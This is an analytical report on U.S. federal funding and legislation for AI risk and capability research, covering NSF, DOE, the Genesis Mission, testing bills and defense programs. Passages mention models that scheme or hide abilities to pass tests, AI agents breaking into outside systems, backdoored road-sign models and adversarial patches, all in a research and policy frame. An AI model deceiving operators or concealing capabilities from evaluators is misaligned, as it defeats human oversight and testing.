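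AI Forge, however, is meant to serve national security, and NSF expects research on these subjects to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Government officials defined the research problems at a workshop with eight leading AI companies, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*. A forum of companies, universities and agencies, administered by a nonprofit, will choose and manage the projects. The companies can offer access to models that no university could build, but they also have an interest in which of their weaknesses the researchers study. NSF's earlier program kept its outside partners out of such choices.

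In April 2025, NSF also began terminating grants that it judged to be out of line with its priorities, and it named misinformation research as one such area. This affects AI risk research because AI-generated fakes can spread false information. The 2020 deepfake law still requires NSF to support some research on manipulated content. There appears to be no public count of how many terminated grants funded AI risk research.

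### The AI institutes

The National AI Research Institutes are much larger than ordinary grants. Each is a group of universities and other partners that works on one theme for five years and can apply for five more. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) counted 25 institutes in November 2024. Federal agencies put an estimated $118.5 million into them in 2023 and $69 million in 2024. By comparison, the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program had $10 million a year.

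In July 2025 NSF, with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub that connects the whole network. Three of the five awards continued institutes that date from 2020, so the number of institutes rose by only two. Adding those two to the council's count of 25 gives 27, but *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes* (Griffin, 2026) puts the total at 29.

Most institutes do capability research, even where the goal is humane. They apply AI to a subject or improve AI methods. Their themes include online education, agriculture, care for older people, physics, new materials and drug discovery.

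Several others have safety, trust or security among their aims, but the sorting rule treats them differently:

- ACTION, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, builds AI agents that help defend computer networks. That is capability research, except where the attackers also use AI.
- The AI Institute in Dynamic Systems, led by the University of Washington, works on the safe control of complex machines in real time. It counts as "both".
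- ARIA, led by Brown University and funded in 2025, aims to make AI assistants safer, more effective and better at adapting to each user, so it is also "both".
- TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, is the closest to pure risk research.

TRAILS was one of seven institutes that NSF announced in 2023 with a combined $140 million. The University of Maryland leads it, and its partners include George Washington University and Morgan State University. NSF and NIST committed $20 million to it over five years. Its researchers study how people affected by an AI system can take part in its design, how users decide whether to trust its answers, and how institutions should govern it. The research on trust is risk assessment, because people who trust a wrong answer can come to harm, while the other two topics are mostly mitigation. The first award is due to end in 2028, when TRAILS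 could apply for another five years.

The law also requires every institute that serves a particular sector to have a component on the "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of AI in that sector. In principle this spreads risk research across the network, but Congress set no minimum size for the component, so an agriculture institute could comply with one ethicist and an annual seminar. The council's description of AgAID, an agriculture institute led by Washington State University, covers labor, water, weather and training for farm workers but does not mention safety.

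NSF has changed its stated reasons for the program. In 2023 it presented the new institutes as part of a federal effort to address the opportunities and risks of AI. In 2025 it presented them as a way to "secure American leadership", in line with the White House's AI Action Plan. The change may not affect research already under way, but applicants can see from it what to emphasize. For fiscal year 2026 NSF asked for continued support for the institutes, which it described as a way to advance "use-inspired" AI research.

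### The National AI Research Resource

Training or even closely studying a large AI model can take more computing power than a university department can afford. The National AI Research Resource is meant to provide it. The 2021 law defined the resource as a system that gives researchers and students computing power, data sets prepared for AI, and tools and support for using them. But Congress created only a task force to plan the resource, and the plan had to cover ownership, security, privacy and civil rights.

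NSF started the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and technology companies. Researchers apply for time on supercomputers and commercial cloud services, or for access to models and data, rather than for cash. NSF and DOE limited the first call to projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, such as testing models and making them more resistant to attack, and chose 35 projects in May 2024. Later calls accepted a much wider range of AI research and teaching. The pilot was still active in 2026. Internet2's *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting Final Report* (2026) covers a four-day, NSF-funded meeting in March for researchers, students, agencies and companies that supply computing.

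In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the resource permanent. Its sponsor, Obernolte, who also sponsored the CAISI bill, told Roll Call and others at the committee meeting that without the resource, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors" by companies that can afford the computing. His larger draft with Trahan would also write the resource into law. The June bill faces the same January deadline as the committee's other bills.

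Obernolte's argument connects shared computing to AI risk. Companies have reasons to play down flaws in their own products, and outside researchers need computing power to look for them. Interpretability research on an open-weight model, for example, requires running the model many thousands of times and recording its internal activity. If universities cannot do this, the public has to rely on what developers disclose.

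But another team could use the same processors to train a stronger model, and the 2021 definition does not favor risk research. Shared computing is therefore best treated as general infrastructure, like a library or a telescope, and only the projects that use it should be classified as risk research or not. Under that approach, the first 35 projects count largely as risk research, and an open call counts as whatever its applicants propose. Counting the whole resource as safety spending would greatly overstate the amount of risk research, but ignoring it would miss some of the few university projects that can study large models. A permanent program could settle how to count it by reserving a fixed share of its computing time for risk research.

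In 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which will provide shared computing to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The hubs will support capability research unless their managers reserve computing time for other work.

### The education and workforce bills

In June 2026 the committee approved three more bills that would assign work to NSF. One would have it support AI literacy in schools, another would expand its AI education and workforce training, and the third would require it to support the training of people who can build trustworthy AI systems. Rep. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, cast the only vote against the AI literacy bill and gave no reason at the meeting.

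The sorting rule leaves out training, but the third bill could still affect how much risk research gets done, because universities need people with testing or verification skills to staff those projects. It would have this effect only if the courses teach those skills. A program that trained ordinary software engineers and added a lecture on ethics could probably carry the same label.

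## The Department of Energy and the defense research agencies

DOE runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories can work with classified weapons data. Few universities can match these resources. Congress has given DOE detailed duties to use AI for science, but almost none to test whether AI models could help someone build a weapon.

### DOE's duties, clause by clause

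DOE's main AI duties are in section 9461 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which comes from the National AI Initiative Act. Section 9462 comes from a separate energy law of December 2020. The table classifies both under the sorting rule and omits administrative clauses.

| Clause | Mandatory? | What DOE is to fund or do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9461(a) | Yes | A program to advance AI tools and improve the reliability of AI methods | Capability, but "both" for reliability |
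| (b)(1) | Yes | AI that improves large simulations | Capability |
| (b)(2) | Yes | Mathematics, statistics and algorithms for AI | Capability |
| (b)(3) | Yes | AI analysis of scientific data | Capability |
| (b)(4) | Yes | Control systems that make better automated decisions | Capability |
| (b)(5) | Yes | Computing hardware designed for AI | Capability |
| (b)(6) | Yes | Standardized data sets for new AI research fields | Capability |
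| (b)(7)(A) | Yes | Explainable algorithms | Both |
| (b)(7)(B) | Yes | Methods for finding and reducing bias | Assessment and mitigation |
| (b)(7)(C) | Yes | Safety and robustness | Depends on the awards |
| (d) | Yes | Supercomputers, upgrades and networks for AI | None |
| (e) | Yes | A report on options for ethics or risk statements in grant applications | None |
| (f) | Yes | A review of DOE's own policies on AI risk | None |
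| 9462(b) | Yes | AI tools for research on veterans' health | Capability |
| 9462(c) | No | Tools for analyzing very large data sets | Capability |

The entry on safety and robustness lists assurance, verification, validation, security and control. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system that decides how much electricity each power plant in a region should supply. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, which might forbid overloading a line. Validation checks that the specification suits the real grid, including on the hottest day of the year. Assurance is the documented case that the system is safe enough to use, and control includes the operators' power to override it. In the fourth research topic, "control" means automated decision-making, so a keyword search would return both uses.

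Congress authorized about $1.15 billion for section 9461 over fiscal years 2021–2025 and reserved none of it for trustworthy AI. Six of the section's seven topics are capability research, but that count does not show how DOE divided the money.

DOE must review how it manages risk in AI projects and issue policies "as necessary" that are consistent with NIST's framework. The framework is voluntary for companies, but this requirement makes it partly binding on DOE, which could still decide that no new policy is necessary.

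The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 expanded DOE's science and computing programs, which include AI among many other subjects. The act does not appear to have added a comparable list of AI risk topics.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, DOE's largest effort to use AI in science, by executive order on November 24, 2025. DOE wants U.S. scientists and engineers to become twice as productive, and their work to have twice the impact, within ten years, as McKenzie (2025) reported from the department's announcement. That would take growth of about 7% a year, and DOE would first have to choose how to measure productivity and impact.

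The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires DOE to build a shared computing platform that combines supercomputers, commercial cloud services, federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. For example, a chemist looking for a better way to extract rare-earth metals could give the task to an AI agent, which would propose molecules, simulate them on a supercomputer, and send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory. The agent would then use the measurements to choose the next batch.

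**Legal basis.** The order cites the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws, but no particular statute. DOE can rely on section 9461 for much of the work, which already requires AI research and computing facilities. The order makes the mission subject to available appropriations, and a later president could revoke the order. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, said Congress should put the mission into law and provide more money for research, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

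**Safeguards.** DOE must protect the platform with cybersecurity and supply-chain measures, vet its users, and enforce rules on classified information, privacy and exports. These measures mainly keep unauthorized people from getting data and models. They do not address mistakes or dangerous designs by an authorized scientist's AI agent. The order also requires DOE to review the "technical and operational standards needed" for robotic laboratories, which could include safety standards, but it does not require research on how AI agents fail.

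Biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields, and a tool that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a harmful one. The legal research group LawAI saw the order as a chance to modernize federal oversight of such dual-use research, but the order does not change that oversight.

DOE must report on the mission every year to the president, not to Congress. The report must cover computing, users, partnerships and scientific results such as publications. The order does not require a count of errors, accidents or results that other laboratories failed to reproduce, so an AI system that doubled the number of papers by producing unreliable ones would look like a success in the report.

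**Progress in 2026.** Gil told FedScoop early in 2026 that DOE would show a first working version of the platform later that year. The order's target for a demonstration was August 21. According to Gil, DOE received more than 5,000 proposals for research projects, a department record. It announced its first selections in July in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). By October it had selected 297 projects.

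The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards made that month, worth $159 million in all. One team will build a computer model that engineers can use to simulate a fusion machine. Others will use AI to design enzymes, map underground heat, run particle accelerators and design chips that survive intense radiation. These projects are capability research. The fusion team will have to check its model against the real machine to make the model useful, but that check will reveal little about how other AI systems fail.

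The Department of Energy's web page *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the platform as an instrument that turns ideas into "trustworthy scientific output". DOE would need error rates from the first projects to support this promise of quality.

The mission has also raised concern about the rest of DOE's research. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview with Zhang (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

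### Testing models for nuclear and other weapons risks

The facts needed to judge whether a chatbot's answers could help someone build a nuclear weapon are often classified, so a company's own staff cannot tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has staff who can make that judgment.

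Most instructions for this work have come from presidents. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, directed DOE to develop tests of whether AI outputs could create nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. His October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* gave DOE 120 days to seek the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks, working with the AI Safety Institute and the NSA.

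The memorandum called for automated evaluations, which testers can repeat with little effort for each new model, and for red-teaming by people, who can follow up on anything worrying. It also called for DOE to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests. It is unclear whether the memorandum still applies.

NNSA has not published scores for individual models. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most AI testing, because a list of the questions a model answered correctly would be a guide to weapons design. But outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models NNSA tested, how hard the questions were or whether a developer changed anything after the tests.

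The best-documented result is a safeguard that Anthropic announced in August 2025 and developed with NNSA and the national laboratories. It is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. NNSA's experts supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to write artificial test conversations, which avoided exposing users' messages to the government. The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic began using it on real conversations.

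Artificial conversations may be easier to sort than real ones, in which a bad actor would try to sound like a student. A classifier could also make no false alarms on 100 harmless test prompts and still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, by the same 3/*n* rule used for the delivery robot. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce up to 30,000 false alarms. The work is useful mitigation, but these tests show only that the classifier recognizes warning signs, not how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

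DOE's laboratories also work on biological risk. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study of whether an AI model with vision and voice capabilities helps people carry out standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells. The study is closer to an uplift study than to a question-and-answer test. Full results do not appear to be public.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

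The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would establish in law an AI testing program at DOE. It would require developers of the largest models to take part, whereas existing federal testing is voluntary.

**Which models it covers.** The bill applies to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For a language model, a common estimate of the number of operations is

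C ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters used for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces of text (tokens) in the training data. A model that used a trillion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the line.

The threshold is easy to apply before training starts, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 was among the best open-weight models of its day. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

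Developers would have to join the program and, on request, give DOE materials such as their models' code, training data and parameters. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

Under the bill, a developer that gave DOE everything it asked for could release a model that did badly in the tests, as long as no other law prevented it. The bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban on release would not stop a company from using an untested model internally.

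DOE would have 90 days to set up the program. It would then run classified tests, including attempts by expert red teams to get past a model's safeguards, and give each developer a report on the risks it found. It would also arrange independent assessments where feasible and recommend ways to contain dangerous systems. DOE would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it at least yearly. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

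The bill calls almost entirely for risk assessment, with some mitigation, nearly the reverse of section 9461. DOE would have to estimate the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of human control, attacks on infrastructure, an adversary using AI as a weapon, and "scheming", meaning a system deceives its operators. It would also assess whether AI might reach superintelligence, which the bill defines as roughly matching or exceeding people at most tasks while being able to escape their control. The options DOE gives Congress would have to include "potential nationalization".

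Some of these terms would be hard to measure. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. If DOE counted such failures, nearly every model would have a high rate of loss of control, and Congress would learn little about disasters from the figure. Tests could also miss scheming, because a model that hides its abilities could look harmless.

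Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A voluntary program cannot test a model whose developer declines to take part, and that developer may have the most to hide. Another argument for the bill is that DOE has secure facilities and experience handling secrets.

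*Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, acknowledged that the bill would not let DOE regulate AI developers but argued that mandatory disclosure, backed by fines, would amount to a regulatory scheme and would grow into a more active one. The first claim is hard to dispute, since a developer could not lawfully release a model without complying. Congress would decide whether the program grows, though the bill does require DOE to propose permanent rules.

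The blog also noted that the bill provides no new money. DOE would need specialists in cyberattacks, biology and machine learning within three months, and it would have to assess effects on civil liberties and labor markets, which are far from its usual work. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected to burdensome regulation in general, which he said could smother American innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

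DOE would have a conflict of interest as well. The Genesis Mission relies on partnerships with AI companies, and under the bill DOE would test those companies' models. Independent assessments would help, but the bill would require DOE to arrange them only "to the extent feasible".

**Status.** Hawley introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. The committee does not appear to have voted on it. The bill will lapse in January, along with the House committee's AI bills, unless it becomes law first. The October 2026 framework from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

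Newer proposals have moved away from DOE. As of December 4, 2026, three proposals would each create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They are the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not. The SAFE draft would also place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use. DOE's laboratories could still supply weapons expertise to a regulator in another department, and NNSA already does something similar for CAISI.

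### Research on assurance at the defense and intelligence agencies

DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), choose most of their programs under broad research powers. No statute gives either agency a list of AI risk topics like the one DOE has. Both have still funded AI risk research for years, because a soldier or an analyst may have to rely on an AI system that an enemy is trying to fool.

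DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built systems that give reasons for their outputs, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led to a decision, and tested them with about 12,700 people. In a 2021 retrospective, program manager David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations did not always improve their decisions. Explanations helped more when the task was hard and when the AI was wrong, but those that took too much effort to follow could make people perform worse. The research counts as "both", and its results suggest that explanations are not always a safeguard.

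A second DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, concerned attacks that trick a system with altered inputs. Researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that works for federal agencies, took more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The patches were designed to make software detect objects that are not there. They were much less reliable outdoors than on a computer because distance, light and angle vary. Some still succeeded, occasionally even against software whose internal design the attacker did not know. The researchers also found that software could often detect the patches as anomalies. The program produced public tools for testing defenses, so it combined assessment and mitigation.

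IARPA's TrojAI program, launched in 2019, sought ways to detect hidden backdoors in AI models. For example, someone could tamper with a model that reads road signs so that it works normally until it sees a stop sign with a small yellow square, which it reads as a speed limit. Ordinary tests would miss this because they would not include the square. NIST ran the program's evaluations, giving each team's detection software a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and scoring how well the software told them apart.

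The teams developed two main methods. One looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters. The other starts from a wrong output and searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces it. The program's final report in 2026 described progress with both methods and listed detection problems that remain unsolved. It also described "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. A detector that finds one has found a real flaw, but the result may be mistaken for evidence of sabotage.

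### The defense authorization acts

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, assigns several duties to assess AI or make it more secure. It gives them mainly to the Defense Department's managers rather than to DARPA.

- A cross-functional team, due by June 1, 2026, must develop a common way to assess the AI models that the department uses, including their performance and security. The framework is due a year later.
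- The department must write a policy on protecting its AI systems from threats such as tampering, and a security framework for the companies that supply them.
- A steering committee on the future of AI must study systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. Its work covers both how the military could adopt such systems and how to reduce their risks.

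Under the sorting rule, the assessment framework counts as risk assessment where it tests for failures and as "both" where it measures general performance. The security work counts as mitigation. The steering committee has the broadest task and the least time. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and its mandate ends that December. Congress asked the committee to consider how people could override advanced systems but did not require it to fund research on the subject.

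The defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026, so its AI provisions were not law. The bill is more likely to pass than a separate AI bill, because Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961. The duties in the fiscal year 2026 act, including the January report, apply whether or not the new bill passes.

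## How the research priorities are written and rewritten

Congress usually names a broad topic for AI research, such as trustworthy AI, and seldom decides which AI failures a laboratory or university should study. Officials in the White House and the agencies turn the topic into programs. Between 2023 and 2026 those officials rewrote the federal priorities for AI research more than once, mostly without new legislation.

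### Who sets the priorities

The National AI Initiative Act requires the director of OSTP to set up an interagency committee (15 U.S.C. 9413). The director co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, NSF or DOE, with the agency rotating every year. The committee coordinates the agencies' AI research and proposes a joint budget to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget request. It also writes a strategic plan.

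The plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for how the agencies will:

- choose the research areas that need federal leadership and money;
- pay for interdisciplinary research over the long term;
- support research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias issues;
- provide data sets;
- provide computing facilities;
- coordinate education and training;
- coordinate the AI research institutes.

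Congress gave the committee until January 1, 2023, to write the plan and requires an update at least every three years. Only one of the seven required items is mainly about risk. A plan that discussed safety research in one paragraph and set aside no money for it would probably comply.

A working group that has existed since 2018 handles the routine coordination. NITRD lists leaders for the group from DOE, NASA, NSF and NIST, including NIST's senior adviser for risk management.

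OSTP and OMB also send the agencies a memo on research priorities, usually once a year. The memo for fiscal year 2028 is dated July 21, 2026, more than 14 months before that fiscal year begins. Agencies consult it when they draft their budget requests, which OMB then reviews. Congress can then fund something else. Agencies are to consider the memo's priorities "as appropriate", so an agency head has some room to depart from them.

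Managers inside each agency make the final choices. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Brian Stone, NSF's acting head, told researchers that NSF's direction was consistent with the 2028 memo (Stone, 2026). He also promised a series of "Dear Colleague Letters", the notices NSF uses to tell applicants what it wants to fund. Applicants can learn much more about NSF's interests from these letters than from the statute.

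### The strategic plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

The Obama administration published the first National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan in October 2016, before the Act was passed. The first Trump administration updated it in June 2019, and the Biden administration updated it again in May 2023. The 2023 update was the first under the Act, and it was almost five months late.

| Subject | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
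|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | Seven | Eight, adding partnerships with industry | Nine, adding international collaboration |
| Safety and security | Explainability, verification, defense against attacks, "value-alignment" | The 2016 text, with new material on attacks | Safe design, testing and security; mentions "existential risk" |
| Ethics | Fairness and accountability in the design of systems | The 2016 text, with an update | Reducing ethical and social risks; promoting "equity" |
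| Evaluation | Standards, benchmarks and testbeds | The 2016 text, with more on technical standards | A wider range of tests, informed by NIST's risk framework |

The 2016 plan discussed software that rewrites itself, a problem many people associate with much later models. It called for research on monitoring such systems, containing them during tests and having them learn what their users value. The Trump administration kept this passage in 2019 and added that attackers could make an AI system do, learn or reveal the wrong thing.

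The technical safety topics therefore stayed in the plans through two changes of president, while the ethical aims changed more. But none of the plans gave a dollar amount for any strategy, so they are weak evidence of what the agencies funded. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program began more than six years after the 2016 plan, and only after a private funder had spent a year negotiating for it.

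### The 2025 request for comments

On April 29, 2025, the government asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan and gave people 30 days to reply. It wanted a plan that would keep the United States the world's leading AI power. It also asked about research that companies were unlikely to do because such research offered no quick commercial return. Some risk research fits that description, since a company earns little by discovering a flaw that its competitors share.

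No new plan appears to have come out by early December 2026. The update was due in May 2026, three years after the 2023 plan, so it is more than six months overdue. NITRD's list of the working group's activities includes the request but no later plan. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, wrote on August 20 that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan, which is probably this one.

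OSTP met a similar requirement during the delay. The CHIPS and Science Act calls for a science strategy after each new National Security Strategy, and OSTP produced the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August. The strategy names AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for battlefield dominance and also prioritizes countering cyberattacks and biological weapons. It does not replace the AI plan, which must also cover topics such as bias, education and the research institutes.

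### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, assigned risk research in far more detail than any statute had. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, a companion to its risk framework covering generative AI, and another companion on secure software development. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for capabilities "through which AI could cause harm", such as hacking and biological design, and to help DOE and NSF make testbeds available.

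DOE had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds, which had to be able to assess AI systems somewhat more capable than those that existed then. The order limited this work to guarding against threats and told DOE to develop "guardrails" as well as tests, so the work counts as assessment and mitigation under the sorting rule. DOE had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and its appropriations allowed.

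Other parts of the order called for capability research. The Defense and Homeland Security departments each had to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. The order also launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which can support either risk or capability research.

The order's most forceful provision used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Researchers could have learned from the results which failures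 the developers were finding.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a new one that made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy and required a review of everything agencies had done under the old order. The new order, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The effects of the revocation were uneven because some of the work had another legal basis or was already finished.

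| Task | Basis | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's support for standards on trustworthy AI | Statute | Still required |
| NSF's research on trustworthy AI | Statute | Still required, with no set amount |
| Yearly report to Congress on AI spending | Statute | Continued; one appeared in May 2026 |
| Update of the strategic plan | Statute | Still required, but overdue |
| NIST's profile for generative AI | Order 14110 | Already published and still available |
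| DOE's tests for weapons risks | Order 14110 | Duty ended; related work continued |
| Pilot of the National AI Research Resource | Order 14110 | Duty ended; pilot continued |
| Companies' reports on red-team results | Order 14110, under the Defense Production Act | Duty ended |

A statute was neither necessary nor sufficient for the work to continue. NSF kept the computing pilot running without the order that had started it, and the AI Safety Institute survived under a new name and with different tasks, while OSTP missed a statutory deadline. The clearest loss was the reporting duty, which bound companies, so no agency could continue it voluntarily.

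### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the action plan on July 23, 2025. The government's page about the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists three pillars: faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of the plan promotes the use and growth of AI, but it also has two substantial items on risk research.

One calls for investment in interpretability, control and robustness. It acknowledges that developers poorly understand how their most advanced models work, which makes the models hard to rely on in defense and other settings where mistakes can cost lives. It recommends that DARPA lead a research program with CAISI and NSF, that agencies and universities hold a hackathon to test AI systems for weaknesses, and that the next strategic plan give these subjects priority. DARPA and NSF announced the research program, AI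 Forge, about ten months later, but the strategic plan has not yet appeared.

The other item calls for an "evaluations ecosystem". NIST was to publish guidance to help agencies test AI systems for their own purposes. NIST, DOE and NSF were to develop the science of measuring AI, and DOE and NSF were to invest in testbeds. CAISI was to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Most of this item falls under "both" in the sorting rule, since an agency could use the same tests to find dangerous failures or to choose the fastest software.

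The Action Plan kept the technical topics of Order 14110 but changed the reasons for them. The Biden order treated safeguards as part of leadership in AI and also sought to protect civil rights and workers. The Action Plan presented reliable systems as something the military and industry need before they can use AI widely. Its concern with bias was mainly about political bias in chatbots, and it asked NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from the risk framework. Research on jailbreaks could fit under either document, but research on discrimination in hiring software would find much less support in the Action Plan.

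### The budget memos and the focus areas of May 2026

The yearly memos show the same shift and then another. The August 2023 memo, for fiscal year 2025, put trustworthy AI first. Axios (2023) reported that the memo called for agencies to seek money for reducing AI's threats to safety, privacy, civil rights, democracy and economic opportunity.

In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) dropped the references to democracy and civil rights from the AI priorities. They asked for research on "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", on resistance to attacks, and on better evaluation methods. In the same paragraph, they also gave priority to new AI designs and to AI for fusion, quantum science, robots and drones.

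The next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), lists four funding priorities in its section on AI and scientific discovery: using AI as a scientific instrument, building AI models for particular sciences, producing data to train them, and connecting AI to laboratory equipment. All four are capability research, and the memo makes support for the Genesis Mission "a central R&D priority". Interpretability and evaluation are not among the four. An agency could still justify funding them under the memo's advice to favor work that industry is unlikely to pursue, but it would have to make that argument itself.

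The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May, repeats almost word for word the phrase about interpretability, controllability and steerability from the memo for fiscal year 2027. Controllability usually means that people can limit, correct or stop a system, and steerability means that they can direct its behavior. Research on stopping a system is mitigation, and research on steerability is "both", because a model that follows instructions closely is safer in some settings and more useful in nearly all of them.

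The supplement sets out six focus areas for AI research:

- **Next-generation AI** covers learning, planning and reasoning, along with efficiency and robustness. It is mostly capability research.
- **Human-AI collaboration** aims at higher productivity, though it also mentions reducing risks from AI.
- **Security and resilience** includes the three terms from the memo, defenses against AI-assisted hacking, and protection against tampering and data leaks. It is the only area mainly about risk.
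- **Data sets, testbeds and training resources** includes benchmarks meant "to spur AI development", which makes it largely capability research.
- **Standards and evaluation** is "both", because its aim is that AI should work well and be widely adopted.
- **Partnerships** concerns American competitiveness and falls outside the rule.

The introduction to these areas lists U.S. "global dominance" in AI as the first aim of the research. That aim could affect which proposals win, even though it does not turn a defense against data theft into capability research. A manager working from this list could defend choosing either of two equally good projects, one on making agents obey a shutdown command and the other on making them reason faster.

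AI is one of the supplement's twelve subject categories, called Program Component Areas. Officials revise the list from time to time, partly to reflect "changing Administration priorities". The supplement reports spending for AI as a whole, not by focus area, so Congress could not tell from the totals whether money had moved from security to next-generation AI.

### Can officials redirect risk research without a new law?

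The claim that they can rests on four premises:

1. Congress describes the research so broadly that very different programs would comply.
2. Officials who answer to the president choose among those programs.
3. The agencies follow those choices when they spend money.
4. Nobody can force them to choose differently.

The claim depends on the research duties being broad, and most of them are. NSF could meet its duty on trustworthy AI with work on fairness one year and on robust drones the next. Some duties are narrower because they name a product or a specific subject, such as NIST's risk framework, its support for bias standards and its research on synthetic content. Officials can reword or neglect these duties, but they cannot lawfully replace them with something else.

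The premise that the White House controls the research priorities is well supported. The three memos came from two administrations and set different priorities under the same Act. The latest was an annex to a report on reforming American science, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) judged that the report and memo could disrupt which scientists and projects the government funds.

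The evidence that agencies follow the priorities is mixed. NSF publicly aligned itself with the 2028 memo, and in 2025 it terminated grants on misinformation and other subjects that no longer fit its priorities. But larger grants on safe learning-enabled systems can run until about 2028, as can the first award to TRAILS, the institute for trustworthy AI. A new priority therefore affects new awards first. No public figures show how much money moved between risk research and capability research after January 2025.

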